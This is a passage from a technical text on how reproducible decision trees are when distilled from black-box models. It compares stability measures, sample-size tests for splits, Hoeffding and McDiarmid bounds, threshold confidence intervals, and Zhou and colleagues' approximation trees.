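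Zhou and colleagues repeatedly distilled a fixed random forest, which classified breast masses from mammograms, into trees of depth three. In 100 runs with pseudo-samples of 1,000 points, the four most common trees appeared 44, 20, 18 and 9 times, and the remaining 9 runs produced other structures. At these frequencies, two runs would produce the same structure only 28% of the time.

However, the first and third of those structures are the same tree with the first two tests swapped. One tests for an irregular shape and then, on both branches, for a sharply defined margin, while the other tests for the margin first. Both then apply the same third test to all four resulting groups. Because every feature in this data set is a yes/no question, both trees sort patients into the same eight groups. The second and fourth structures are related in the same way. Merging each pair gives shares of 62%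 and 29% and raises the chance of a match to 47%.

| Students of a random forest | Commonest structure | Two refits match | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees as counted (44, 20, 18, 9, others) | 44% | 28% | 2.1–2.3 |
| Same trees, reordered versions merged (62, 29, others) | 62% | 47% | 1.3–1.5 |
| Rule lists after stabilization (94, 5, 1) | 94% | 89% | 0.4 |

The ranges allow for every way of dividing the last 9 runs. The rule lists in the bottom row come from the same mammography data, after a procedure that enlarges the pseudo-sample until one structure is reliably selected.

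Zhou and colleagues guarded against this problem for another kind of student, algebraic formulas, which they simplified first so that $x+y$ and $y+x$ would count as the same formula. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) similarly rewrites each tree as a minimal logical formula, an "or" of several "and" conditions, and treats trees with the same formula as one. The method found two trees with identical predictions but very different variable importance scores among near-optimal trees fitted to four real data sets without a teacher. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) also warns that such duplicates can distort measures of variable importance.

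According to *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025), rewriting trees as logical formulas can take exponential time and memory, and it can give the wrong answer unless the user respects two constraints. For small students, checking every combination of test answers is enough. Two trees of depth three contain at most 14 different tests between them, so an analyst can check all 16,384 combinations, except impossible ones such as an income both below 30,000 and above 40,000. A logical formula treats thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51 as different conditions, so the analyst has to round thresholds or allow a tolerance first.

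The order of the rules in a rule list usually affects its predictions. Before stabilization, two of the three most common lists on the mammography data contained the same three rules with the first two swapped. These lists appeared in 21 and 19 of the 100 runs. A patient who satisfies both swapped rules can get a different risk from each list, but a measure of overlap between unordered rule sets, such as the Dice-Sorensen index, would score the lists as identical.

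Structure counts also depend on how many layers are compared. In their 2018 paper on approximation trees, Zhou and colleagues counted structures separately for the top four and top five layers. Including another layer can split one structure into several but can never merge two, so the count for the whole tree may be high even when the root and second level never change.

### A distance between trees

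A structure count treats a tree with one changed split at the bottom as no closer than a tree with nothing in common. Bertsimas and Digalakis instead measure how far apart two trees are. They describe each path from root to leaf by the range of values it allows for every feature and by the class it predicts. The distance between paths $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N}\frac{|u_j^p-u_j^q|+|l_j^p-l_j^q|}{2(u_j-l_j)}+\sum_{j\in\mathcal C}\frac{\lVert c_j^p-c_j^q\rVert_1}{c_j}+\lambda\,\mathbb 1(k^p\neq k^q).$$

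The first sum covers numerical features, where $u_j^p$ and $l_j^p$ are the upper and lower limits that path $p$ sets on feature $j$, and $u_j-l_j$ is the feature's full range. The second sum covers categorical features, where $c_j^p$ marks with ones and zeros which of the $c_j$ categories the path allows. The last term adds a penalty $\lambda$ if the paths predict different classes.

To compare whole trees, the method pairs up their paths in the way that makes the total distance smallest. If one tree has more paths, each leftover path $p$ adds a weight $w(p)$, which is the share of the range (or of the categories) that the path still allows, summed over the features it restricts:

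$$d(T_1,T_2)=\min_{\text{pairings}}\Big[\sum_{\text{pairs}}d(p,q)+\sum_{\text{leftover}}w(p)\Big].$$

A standard linear program finds the best pairing quickly. For trees of depth at most $D$, the distance cannot exceed $2^D(2D+\lambda)$, and dividing by this maximum expresses it as a percentage. Bertsimas and Digalakis suggest $\lambda=2D$, which gives the ranges and the labels equal weight.

For one-split trees, $D=1$ and $\lambda=2$, so the maximum is $2\times(2+2)=8$. The starting tree in this example predicts "no default" if the first feature is at most 0.5 and "default" otherwise.

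- **Moving the threshold to 0.6.** The upper limit of the left path moves by 0.1, which costs $0.1/2=0.05$. The lower limit of the right path moves by the same amount. The total is 0.10, or 1.25% of the maximum.
- **Switching to the second feature at 0.5.** The left path no longer limits the first feature, which costs 0.25, and now limits the second, which costs another 0.25. The right path costs the same. The total is 1.0, or 12.5% of the maximum.

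By this measure, switching features is ten times as large a change as shifting the threshold. If the second feature is the near copy described earlier, comparing predictions reverses the ranking, because the switch changes about 1% of them and the shift changes 10%. The ranking by distance is more relevant to an auditor who wants to know which features the network uses. But the distance doesn't depend on how the features are related, so it would still be 12.5% if they were independent and the trees disagreed on half of all inputs.

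Reversing both labels of the original tree produces a tree that disagrees with it on every input, yet the distance between the two is again 12.5%. Matching each path with its counterpart would incur a penalty of 2 for each mismatched label, so the method pairs the left path of one tree with the right path of the other, where the labels match and only the ranges differ.

The percentages also depend on the depth limit used for scaling. If the limit is four and $\lambda$ is 8, the maximum is 256, so the same feature switch scores 0.4%.

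Bertsimas and Digalakis illustrate the distance with trees for patients with sarcoma, a rare cancer. The trees were fitted to real outcomes, without a teacher. They trained a tree of depth at most four on half of the training data, then retrained it on the full training set. With ordinary cross-validation, the tree shrank from four levels to two and from five features to two, a distance of 11.21%. With their own method, which favours a tree close on average to many others, the features stayed the same and one threshold moved by about 7% of its range, a distance of 0.18%.

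A score of 11.21% is substantial. In a separate test, Bertsimas and Digalakis shifted every threshold in a tree at random. Shifts of up to 10% gave an average distance of 1.5%, and shifts of up to 100% gave only 12.5%. Refits are unlikely to reach the theoretical maximum in practice, because it requires trees that split on entirely different features at the extreme ends of their ranges. The calculation uses only the two trees, so it applies equally to students of a neural network, but judging what counts as a large distance there would require refits of that network's own students.

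### The measures side by side

The table shows five measures for simple pairs of trees. Inputs are spread evenly, and features are independent except in the near-copy row. Region stability requires thresholds to match exactly. In the fourth row, both trees predict "default" only if two features exceed 0.5, but they test the features in opposite orders. Each tree stops splitting once the prediction is determined. The distance in that row uses $D=2$ and $\lambda=4$.

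| Pair of trees | Same predictions | Region stability | Jaccard | Structure class | Path distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 or 0.6 | 90% | 0% | 1 | same | 1.25% |
| Feature replaced by a near copy | 99% | 0% | 0 | different | 12.5% |
| Labels reversed | 0% | 0% | 1 | same | 12.5% |
| Two tests in opposite order | 100% | 25% | 1 | different | 1.6% |
| No splits in either tree | 100% | 100% | undefined | same | 0% |

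Bertsimas and Digalakis intend their distance to ignore the order of splits. It does so for the toy network's two perfect trees, which have the same four paths. In the fourth row it does not fully ignore the order, because the first test alone determines the answer for some inputs, and the order changes which inputs those are.

The last row shows a limitation of every measure, since a tree that gives all applicants the same answer is perfectly stable. Turney made the more general point that strengthening a learning procedure's preference for particular models raises stability, whether or not it leads toward the right ones. Fidelity does not always reveal the problem either, because if the network approves 90% of applicants, a tree that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90%.

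### How many refits are enough

A few refits give only a rough estimate of how often a structure recurs. If ten refits all give the same structure, its true share of refits could still be as low as 74% (the lower 95% confidence limit). With 100 identical refits, the limit is 97%. For the depression-screening questionnaire, with a random forest as the teacher, Zhou and colleagues found the most common tree in 86 of 100 runs, which is compatible with a true share of 78% to 91%.

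Having few refits also biases the other summaries. Summing the squares of the observed shares counts every refit as a match for itself, so ten refits with ten different structures would appear to match 10% of the time. Counting only pairs of distinct refits corrects this and gives zero. With ten refits, entropy cannot exceed about 3.3 bits, even if more refits would produce many more structures.

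For prediction agreement, Turney shows that the standard error over $m$ independent repeats is at most $0.5/\sqrt m$, or 16 percentage points for ten repeats and 5 for a hundred. Testing the same few students on more inputs cannot remove the variation between students. A hundred refits yield 4,950 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each refit appears in 99 of them. Treating them as independent observations makes the error bars far too narrow. Resampling whole refits avoids this.

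### What to report

To interpret a stability figure, readers need to know what changed between refits and what was held fixed, especially whether the teacher stayed the same. The result also depends on the size of the pseudo-sample, how it was generated, and the depth limit. For a structure count, readers also need to know how it treats thresholds and reordered splits; for a path distance, the values of $D$ and $\lambda$; and for prediction agreement, the distribution of inputs.

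An adequate report for the bank's network might read as follows (the numbers are invented). The analyst fitted 100 trees of depth three to one fixed network, each on 50,000 fresh inputs made by adding noise to real records. Fidelity on held-out applicants was between 93% and 94%, compared with 80% for a tree with no splits. The analyst compared tree structures without their thresholds and counted trees that differed only in the order of their splits as the same. The most common structure appeared 71 times (95% interval 61% to 79%), and two refits had the same structure 55% of the time. All 100 trees had the same first two levels, and pairs of trees gave the same prediction for 97% of held-out applicants on average. An auditor could rely on the first two levels of such a tree and would know to treat the third with caution.

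## How many pseudo-samples one split needs

The earlier example of a near tie assumed a known gap of 0.01 between the two best splits. An analyst who distils a real network knows neither the gap nor how much individual inputs vary, and has to estimate both from the pseudo-sample before deciding whether the sample is large enough. In a 2018 paper, Zhou and colleagues developed a test that estimates the chance that a fresh pseudo-sample of the same size would lead to a different split at a given node. They mostly used random forests as teachers, but the test uses only the teacher's outputs on independently generated inputs, so it applies unchanged to a neural network.

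### The difference between two Gini scores

Suppose two candidate splits at one node have average Gini indices $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ on $n$ generated points. A lower index is better, so split 1 ranks first if $\hat\Delta=\hat g_1-\hat g_2$ is negative. The true difference $\Delta$ is the value an infinitely large pseudo-sample would give.

For each split, side and class, Zhou and colleagues average the pseudo-labels over the whole pseudo-sample, counting points on the other side as zero. With $k$ classes this gives $4k$ averages, which are jointly normal in large samples by the central limit theorem. The difference between the Gini scores is a smooth function of these averages, so it is approximately normal too:

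$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\Delta-\Delta)\;\to\;N(0,\sigma^2).$$

There is a shorter route to $\sigma$. Let $y$ be a point's list of class probabilities and $\theta_s$ the average list on the side to which split $s$ sends the point. The point's squared error under that split is $e_s=\sum_j (y_j-\theta_{s,j})^2$, and expanding the square gives

$$\hat g_1-\hat g_2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\,(e_{1,i}-e_{2,i}).$$

The difference between a point's squared errors under the two splits measures how much better one split fits that point, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these differences. An analyst can compute $\sigma$ in one pass over the pseudo-sample. Estimating the averages $\theta_s$ from the same points adds some error, but it shrinks like $1/n$, faster than the sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

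Unlike this formula, the 2018 paper's formula for $\sigma$ treats the share of points on each side of a split as known in advance and omits a division by that share. The two errors almost cancel for the toy network's two splits (the printed formula gives 0.057 and the correct value is 0.063), but they may not cancel when a split is very uneven.

### Agreement with a fresh pseudo-sample

To show that split 1 is truly better, the analyst only has to compare $\hat\Delta$ with its own standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt n$. To show that a refit would choose split 1 again takes more data, because the refit's estimate $\hat\Delta^*$ has a sampling error of its own. The two pseudo-samples are independent, so their variances add:

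$$\hat\Delta^*-\hat\Delta\;\sim\;N\!\left(0,\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right).$$

The refit agrees if $\hat\Delta^*$ is also negative. For an error rate of $\alpha$, the test therefore requires

$$\hat\Delta<-z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad n>\frac{2z_\alpha^2\sigma^2}{\hat\Delta^2},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$ (1.645 for 5%). The 2018 paper prints the first inequality without the minus sign. Read literally, that version would pass every split that is ahead at all, since a negative number is always smaller than a positive one.

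With $\sigma=0.5$ and a 5% error rate, an observed gap of 0.01 requires about 13,500 points, and a gap of 0.001 requires about 1.35 million. Without the factor of 2, a gap of 0.01 would require about 6,800 points, which is enough to conclude that the leading split is better but not that a refit would choose it again. If the true gap is 0.01, a refit on 13,500 points picks the wrong split about 1% of the time, and two refits disagree about 2% of the time.

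To choose between the toy network's two splits, the test needs about 61 applicants if the pseudo-labels are randomly drawn classes. If they are exact probabilities, the formula gives less than one. The normal approximation doesn't hold for a sample that small, so the figure only means that this choice is never in doubt.

Zhou and colleagues set limits of 5,000 and 50,000 points for their small neural network. If $\sigma$ were 0.5, these would be enough to resolve gaps as small as about 0.016 and 0.005, respectively. The actual smallest gaps depend on the $\sigma$ of that network's splits.

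### Enlarging the pseudo-sample

The analyst starts with a modest pseudo-sample and enlarges it if the test fails. Suppose the test at size $n$ gives a p-value $p_n$ above $\alpha$. The ratio of the gap to $\sigma$ does not depend on the sample size, so the test statistic should grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The size at which it would reach the required level is

$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_{p_n}}\right)^2.$$

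For example, suppose the gap is 0.015 at 1,000 points, with $\sigma=0.5$. The test statistic is 0.67 and the p-value is 0.25, so the rule requires about 6,000 points. If the gap at 6,000 points is only 0.011, the requirement rises to about 11,200. Zhou and colleagues note that the procedure usually takes a few such rounds.

When the gap is very small, the required sample can become impractically large, so they also set a cap. If the pseudo-sample reaches the cap, the algorithm takes whichever split is ahead. On the depression questionnaire, where the teacher was a random forest, they report that a split could need 500,000 points, the cap, although there were only 836 real patients. They suspect that the many possible questions and cut-offs left the best splits indistinguishable.

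### More than two candidates

A node usually has many candidate splits, so Zhou and colleagues test the leading split against each rival separately and add up the p-values. The chance that at least one rival overtakes the leader in a refit is at most the sum of the separate chances, however the candidates are correlated. The leader passes if the total p-value is below $\alpha$.

If 100 rivals are all 0.01 behind, each p-value has to be below 0.0005. This raises $z$ from 1.645 to 3.29 and the required pseudo-sample from 13,500 to about 54,000. With 10,000 such rivals it would be about 98,000, so the required sample grows slowly with the number of rivals. Rivals that are far behind add almost nothing to it. If one rival is 0.01 behind and the other 99 are 0.05 behind, the 99 add practically zero to the total of the p-values at 13,500 points.

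The method has two practical weaknesses. First, Zhou and colleagues suggest putting the summed p-value into the enlargement rule, but the sum can exceed one when there are many close rivals, and the rule then gives no result. Comparing only the best two splits, which they offer as an alternative, avoids this. Second, they discard clearly inferior rivals as they go to save computation. The p-values of those rivals no longer count towards the total, although a large number of them could add up to a real risk.

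For continuous features, the closest competing splits are often neighbouring thresholds on the same feature. Zhou and colleagues consider only thresholds halfway between adjacent values in the original training data. This keeps the list finite and independent of the pseudo-sample, but a feature with 1,000 distinct values still has 999 candidate thresholds, many of them nearly tied. If the aim is to reproduce the choice of feature but not the exact threshold, comparing the best split on each feature makes more sense.

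### The winner's gap is too large on average

The test uses the same pseudo-sample to pick the leader and to measure its lead. A split often leads partly by chance, so the observed gap tends to exceed the true one. With a true gap of 0.01, $\sigma=0.5$ and 1,000 points, the leading split is ahead by 0.015 on average. Calculating the sample size from that gap gives 6,000 points, less than half of the 13,500 that the true gap requires. Even two truly tied splits show an average gap of 0.013 at 1,000 points.

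The 5% error rate limits the chance that a split passes the test and a refit then disagrees. Among splits that have already passed, the chance of disagreement can be higher than 5%. If two splits are exactly tied, for example, one of them passes a single test about 2% of the time, and a refit then picks the other split half the time.

Repeated testing makes this worse because each enlargement gives a tied split another chance to pass. After ten rounds, the probability that it has passed at least once could be as high as 20%, and without a cap it would be certain to pass eventually. Testing repeatedly until the result is significant therefore makes a procedure less conservative, although Zhou and colleagues cite it, along with the multiple comparisons, as a reason their control of the error rate is conservative. They are right about the multiple comparisons, since adding up p-values ignores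 the correlation between rivals. That effect may well have been the stronger one in their simulation, where all 100 refits of one random forest gave the same tree at the largest cap.

An analyst can remove the bias by picking the leading split on one pseudo-sample and measuring its lead on a second, independent one. To allow for repeated testing, they can fix the number of rounds in advance and divide the allowed error rate among them, or use a test designed for continuous checking, like those mentioned earlier for streaming trees.

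### Bounds from streaming trees

Researchers working on data streams had to make the same choice of sample size long before anyone studied it in distillation. *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (Domingos and Hulten, 2000) introduced the Hoeffding trees mentioned earlier, which were trained without a teacher model.

Their rule comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a variable has range $R$, the average of $n$ independent observations exceeds the true mean by more than

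$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{R^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$. Domingos and Hulten split the node once the best feature leads the second-best by more than $\varepsilon$. The inequality holds for any distribution, so the analyst does not need to estimate $\sigma$ or rely on a normal approximation.

They give an example in which the lead is 10% of $R$. An error probability of 0.1% then takes 380 examples, and reducing it a thousandfold takes only 345 more, whereas halving the lead quadruples the number of examples needed. (The figure of 380 matches the two-sided form of the inequality. The formula above gives 345.)

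They also bound the error of the whole tree. Let $p$ be the chance that an input reaching a given level of the tree ends in a leaf there. On average, an input's path through the Hoeffding tree differs from its path through the tree grown on unlimited data with probability at most $\delta/p$. Two refits can each differ from the unlimited-data tree, so their paths differ from each other with probability at most $2\delta/p$. The probability that two refits' paths differ is close to one minus region stability, so the bound is attractive for distillation, but it holds only if $\delta$ is the actual error rate at each node.

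Rutkowski, Pietruczuk and colleagues showed in *Decision trees for mining data streams based on the McDiarmid's bound* that Hoeffding's inequality does not justify the rule. The inequality applies to sums of independent terms, and neither the Gini index nor information gain (the reduction in entropy) is such a sum. Each point's contribution depends on the class proportions in its part of the node, and therefore on the other points there.

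They replaced it with McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any function of independent observations as long as replacing one observation can change the function only slightly. For the Gini index, this leads to

$$n>\frac{64\,\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,\hat\Delta^2}.$$

That is 64 times the Hoeffding figure for $R=1$. In one of their examples, confirming a gap of 0.354 with 97.5% confidence takes 942 points. Information gain needs even more points, because replacing one example can change it by up to about $(\log_2 n)/n$. With three classes and 500,000 examples, their bound still requires a gap of 0.85, and the largest possible gain is 1.58.

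Hoeffding's rule would have another problem even if the scores were simple averages. If each score can vary over a range $R$, the difference between two scores can vary over $2R$, so the rule needs four times as many points as it would for a range of $R$. The table compares the requirements at a 5% error rate, with $\sigma=0.5$ for the normal approximation and $R=1$ for the Hoeffding rule.

| Requirement | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.01 | Gap 0.001 |
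|---|---|---|---|
| Leader truly better, normal approximation | 68 | 6,800 | 680,000 |
| Refit agrees, one rival | 135 | 13,500 | 1.35 million |
| Refit agrees, 100 equally close rivals | 540 | 54,000 | 5.4 million |
| Hoeffding rule as published | 150 | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| Hoeffding rule with the range doubled | 600 | 60,000 | 6 million |
| McDiarmid bound for the Gini index | 9,600 | 960,000 | 96 million |

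For distillation, the normal approximation seems the better choice. Rutkowski and colleagues' objection is correct, but it concerns guarantees that hold at every sample size and for every distribution. In a pseudo-sample of thousands of points, the dependence between points changes the score difference by an amount of order $1/n$, which is negligible next to the sampling error. The McDiarmid bound is wide enough to cover the worst case, which a network's smooth probabilities rarely approach. It is still useful when the normal approximation is doubtful because a node receives very few points or a split cuts off a very small group.

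### How far the threshold moves

A refit can choose the same feature and still move the threshold. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, state that the error in the threshold shrinks like $1/n$, which is very fast. For a feature spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, they give the approximate 95% interval

$$\hat x\pm\frac{3(b-a)}{2(n-1)},$$

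where $\hat x$ is the fitted threshold. An earlier version of the paper has $n$ in place of $n-1$ and turns the interval into a sample-size formula. For a feature that runs from 0 to 1, Lu and Lee's formula asks for only 150 points to locate the threshold to within 0.01.

The 3 comes from the distance to the nearest generated point. The chance that none of the points falls within $d$ of the best threshold is about $e^{-2nd/(b-a)}$, which is 5% when $d=3(b-a)/(2n)$. So the interval describes how close the nearest available threshold is to the best one. The next step in the proof is to infer that the threshold CART chooses must be equally close, because it scores at least as well on the sample. This is wrong because a threshold further away can score better on a particular sample by chance. Both versions of the paper contain this error.

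The lemma also assumes a procedure that, unlike ordinary CART, weights each point by its distance from the previous one. The sums in the splitting score then approximate integrals, and for a smooth function of one feature they do so accurately enough for the $1/n$ rate. CART weights all points equally, so chance variation in how many points fall in each region affects the score.

The simplest case in which this matters is a network whose output is $f(x)=x$, with $x$ spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best threshold is 0.5. At the fitted threshold, the output lies halfway between the average outputs on the two sides, so an error in those averages moves the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the midpoint of the two averages has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{48n}$. Moving the threshold also moves the midpoint, by half as much, which doubles the effect. The standard deviation of the fitted threshold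 is therefore

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{48n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{12n}}\approx\frac{0.29}{\sqrt n}.$$

At 1,000 points the correct 95% margin is about 0.018, but Lu and Lee's interval has a margin of 0.0015, which is twelve times too narrow. The interval contains the best threshold only about 13% of the time. More data make the coverage worse, because the interval shrinks like $1/n$ while the error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. Locating the threshold to within 0.01 takes about 3,200 points, not the 150 that their interval implies.

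### When other features also affect the output

Lu and Lee make another simplification, which matters more for real networks. They replace the network with a function of one feature by averaging its output over all the others, and say that the split search handles this averaging implicitly. But CART chooses splits using the individual outputs. Two applicants with the same income can receive different predicted risks because they differ in other ways, and this variation acts as noise when CART looks for a split on income.

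Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing bagging*, found that when the average output is smooth, the error in a split's threshold shrinks only like $1/n^{1/3}$ with $n$ points, so halving it takes eight times as many points. Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, derived the exact limiting distribution of the threshold for a tree with one split. Neither paper involves a teacher, but the theory covers any smooth average output with variation around it, including the output of most neural networks.

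Banerjee and McKeague show that, in large samples,

$$n^{1/3}(\hat d-d_0)\;\approx\;\left(\frac ab\right)^{2/3}C,$$

where $\hat d$ is the fitted threshold, $d_0$ the best one, and $C$ a random variable with a fixed distribution that lies between about $-1$ and $1$ in 95% of cases. The constants are

$$a^2=\sigma^2(d_0)\,p,\qquad b=\frac{|f'(d_0)|\,p}{2}-\frac{|\beta_u-\beta_l|\,p^2}{8}\left(\frac1F+\frac1{1-F}\right).$$

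Here $\sigma^2(d_0)$ is the variance of the output among inputs at the threshold, $p$ is the density of inputs there, $f'(d_0)$ is the slope of the average output, $\beta_l$ and $\beta_u$ are the average outputs on the two sides, and $F$ is the share of inputs below the threshold. A threshold is hard to reproduce if other features strongly affect the output or if the average output is nearly flat near the threshold.

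Bühlmann and Yu's formula for the constant omitted the second term of $b$. They assumed that the two averages $\beta_l$ and $\beta_u$ converge at the faster $1/\sqrt n$ rate, but Banerjee and McKeague showed that they converge at the same slower rate as the threshold. The correction widens the distribution but does not change the threshold's rate.

Adding a second feature, $z$, to the earlier example shows the size of the effect. The network's output is now $x+z/2$, with $z$ also spread evenly from 0 to 1 and independent of $x$. CART still splits on $x$, and the best threshold is still 0.5. The formulas give $a=0.144$ and $b=0.25$, so the 95% margin is about $0.69/n^{1/3}$.

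| Network output | Error shrinks like | Margin at 1,000 points | Points for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump in $x$ | $1/n$ | 0.0015 | 150 |
| $x$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.018 | 3,200 |
| $x+z/2$ | $1/n^{1/3}$ | 0.07 | 330,000 |

The type of pseudo-label affects the last row too. If the analyst rescales the output to a probability and draws class labels from it, the variance at the threshold rises 27-fold. This triples the margin, and the same precision takes 27 times as many points. Using the most probable class instead takes about twice as many points as using the exact output. Each label then jumps between classes at a value of $x$ that depends on $z$, so the average over $z$ is still smooth.

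Banerjee and McKeague's simulations on a steep S-shaped curve with added noise show the slow rate in practice. Increasing the sample by a factor of 27, from 75 to 2,000 points, shortened their standard interval only by a factor of three, from 0.231 to 0.077. Banerjee and McKeague also analysed 340 measurements of a wetland plant in the Florida Everglades to find the phosphorus level at which it declines. The estimated threshold was 12.8 parts per billion, but the narrowest of their four 95% intervals ran from 8.5 to 17.1.

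The $1/n$ rate holds when the output jumps at the threshold. If the output is a single step and nothing else affects it, CART always places the threshold between the nearest generated points on either side of the step. Software that uses the midpoint between them then gives Lu and Lee's 95% interval almost exactly. Lu and Lee tested their interval on such a step function, which explains why it contained the true threshold about 95% of the time with 500 or more points. Banerjee and McKeague generally warn against assuming a jump, because the resulting intervals are misleadingly narrow when the curve is smooth.

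Thresholds may therefore be steadier when the teacher is a random forest than when it is a neural network. A forest's output changes only in steps, so with enough points the threshold settles on one of them. A standard network's probabilities change continuously with its numerical inputs, so the threshold's variation between pseudo-samples shrinks at the slower rate. An analyst can measure this variation without knowing the constants $a$ and $b$ by fitting the split to several fresh pseudo-samples.

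Testing neighbouring thresholds as rivals therefore takes many points. In the example with two features, a threshold of 0.50 has an average squared error only 0.000025 lower than a threshold of 0.51. The test for agreement with a refit, which works for any score that is an average, would need about 1.8 million points to separate them. For most explanations, reporting the threshold as a range would be more sensible.

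### Exact ties

If two splits are exactly tied, $\Delta$ is zero and the required sample size is infinite, so the split oscillation described earlier never stops. In an example from Banerjee and McKeague, the output is $x^2$ with $x$ spread evenly from $-1$ to $1$, and the thresholds $-0.71$ and $0.71$ are tied for best. More points bring the fitted threshold closer to one of these values, but which one still depends on the sample.

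Lu and Lee distinguish ties between separate thresholds from ties over a whole interval. A tie over an interval is harmless if no input can fall inside that interval. For example, if a feature takes only the values 0 and 1, every threshold in between gives the same tree. Ties between separate thresholds, or between different features, change the tree a reader sees.

Oscillation requires two splits to have identical true scores, so that sampling error breaks the tie differently in each refit. Symmetric outputs and duplicated features can both produce such ties. In the published version, Lu and Lee argue that oscillation rarely happens in practice because two splits almost never produce identical scores on a sample, but the sample scores don't need to be identical. They add that either split is a reasonable choice because the two are equivalent. The splitting scores are equivalent, but an auditor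 who sees only a low age threshold will draw a different conclusion from one who sees only a high threshold.

Domingos and Hulten's algorithm for data streams similarly treats the top attributes as tied once $\varepsilon$ falls below a limit set by the user. It then splits on the attribute that currently scores highest, since waiting longer would waste examples. This is sensible for prediction, but for explanation the useful part is the limit, which determines when the analyst can stop querying the network.

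A finite pseudo-sample can show that a gap is too small to matter, even though it cannot distinguish a very small gap from an exact tie. With a million points and $\sigma=0.5$, the standard error is 0.0005. If the observed gap is also 0.0005, the true gap is probably below about 0.0013. The analyst can then fit the split on perhaps a hundred fresh pseudo-samples, as Lu and Lee suggest for identifying oscillation, and count how often each feature and threshold is chosen. If income is chosen 52 times and rent 48 times, the explanation should name both.

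## Growing a whole tree from stabilized splits

A refit reproduces a tree only if it reproduces every split. Two algorithms therefore try to stabilize each split before moving on to the splits below it. The approximation tree of Zhou and colleagues enlarges the pseudo-sample until a refit would probably choose the same split. The distillation decision tree of Lu and Lee chooses each split about a hundred times and keeps the most common choice.

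### The approximation tree

The approximation tree grows from the root down. At each node the algorithm works as follows:

1. It lists the candidate splits as described earlier, but only from the real training records that reach the node.
2. It generates a first batch of inputs by adding noise to those same records, checks that the results stay within the node's limits, and collects the teacher's class probabilities for them.
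3. It tests whether the leading split would win again on a fresh pseudo-sample.
4. If the test fails, it generates as many further inputs as the test calls for and compares the splits again.
5. Once the test passes or the pseudo-sample reaches a cap, it makes the leading split and repeats the procedure in both child nodes.

Each node gets its own pseudo-sample, so deeper splits no longer run short of points. Because the list of candidates is fixed, two refits can also choose exactly the same threshold, which almost never happens when the thresholds depend on the generated inputs.

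The simulation described at the start was an easy problem, yet all 100 copies of one random forest shared a structure only when the cap was a million points per node. Zhou and colleagues had trained the forest on 1,000 simulated records with five independent features and an outcome that followed an almost tree-shaped rule. The copies had five layers, and the error rate was 10% per split. Even with five features, some splits needed between 100,000 and a million points.

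For each of eight real data sets, they also copied one forest 100 times, with six-layer trees and a cap of 500,000. For comparison, they grew trees from a single pseudo-sample nine times as large as the training data. The table shows how many different structures appeared in the 100 runs and how often the most common one appeared. Two trees count as the same only if their thresholds also match.

| Data set | Features | Single sample: structures | Single sample: commonest | Approximation tree: structures | Approximation tree: commonest |
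|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 88 | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model failures | 18 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Cardiotocography | 30 | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 11 | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 10 | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 11 | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 6 | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |

The improvement is large, but the approximation trees could make far more queries. The depression forest learned from 500 people in this comparison, so the single pseudo-sample had 4,500 points, while an approximation tree could use up to 500,000 at each of up to 31 splits. Zhou and colleagues accept that an enormous single sample would do about as well. The experiment therefore supports generating more data, and the test is a way to concentrate that data where competing splits are close. Fidelity changed little, since all the trees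 matched their forests on roughly 80% of inputs or more.

The four data sets with 18 or more features gave more stable trees than the four with 11 or fewer, and the six-feature car data gave the least stable trees of all. With only eight data sets this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that near ties in the teacher itself matter more for stability than the number of candidate splits.

### From one split to the whole tree

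With an error rate of 10% per split, a tree with many splits is unlikely to repeat, because the chances multiply, as in the earlier example. If each of 15 splits repeated 90% of the time, the whole tree would repeat only $0.9^{15}$, or 21%, of the time. A full six-layer tree, with 31 splits, would repeat 4% of the time.

The observed results were far better than this. All 100 trees were identical in the simulation, and at least 13 were identical on every real data set. One reason is that 10% is an upper bound. Many splits have a clear winner and repeat practically every time, and the summed p-values overstate the risk for the rest.

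Refits also reproduce close splits more than 90% of the time, because the test allows for sampling error in both the original pseudo-sample and the refit. At the sample size the test requires for a given true gap, a refit picks the worse of two splits only about 3.5% of the time. If all 15 splits in a tree were that close, the correct tree would still appear in 59% of refits. With 31 such splits, it would appear in 33%.

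The average repeat rate of the splits can also be estimated from how often the whole tree repeats. In a tree with 31 splits, if the most common structure appears in 86% of runs, this implies that each split repeats about 99.5% of the time on average. For the car data, where the most common structure appears in 13% of runs, the average is still about 94%. Small differences in how often splits repeat therefore produce large differences in how often whole trees repeat.

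An analyst who wants the whole tree to repeat 90% of the time can divide the allowed 10% chance of a different tree among the splits. With 15 splits, each gets 0.67%, and a close split needs about 3.7 times as many points as it would if allowed the full 10%. With 31 splits, it needs 4.5 times as many. Zhou and colleagues mention such a correction but did not try it.

No correction helps a split that reaches the cap, as happened on the depression questionnaire. The 10% error rate therefore did not guarantee the 86 out of 100, which is an empirical result for one forest.

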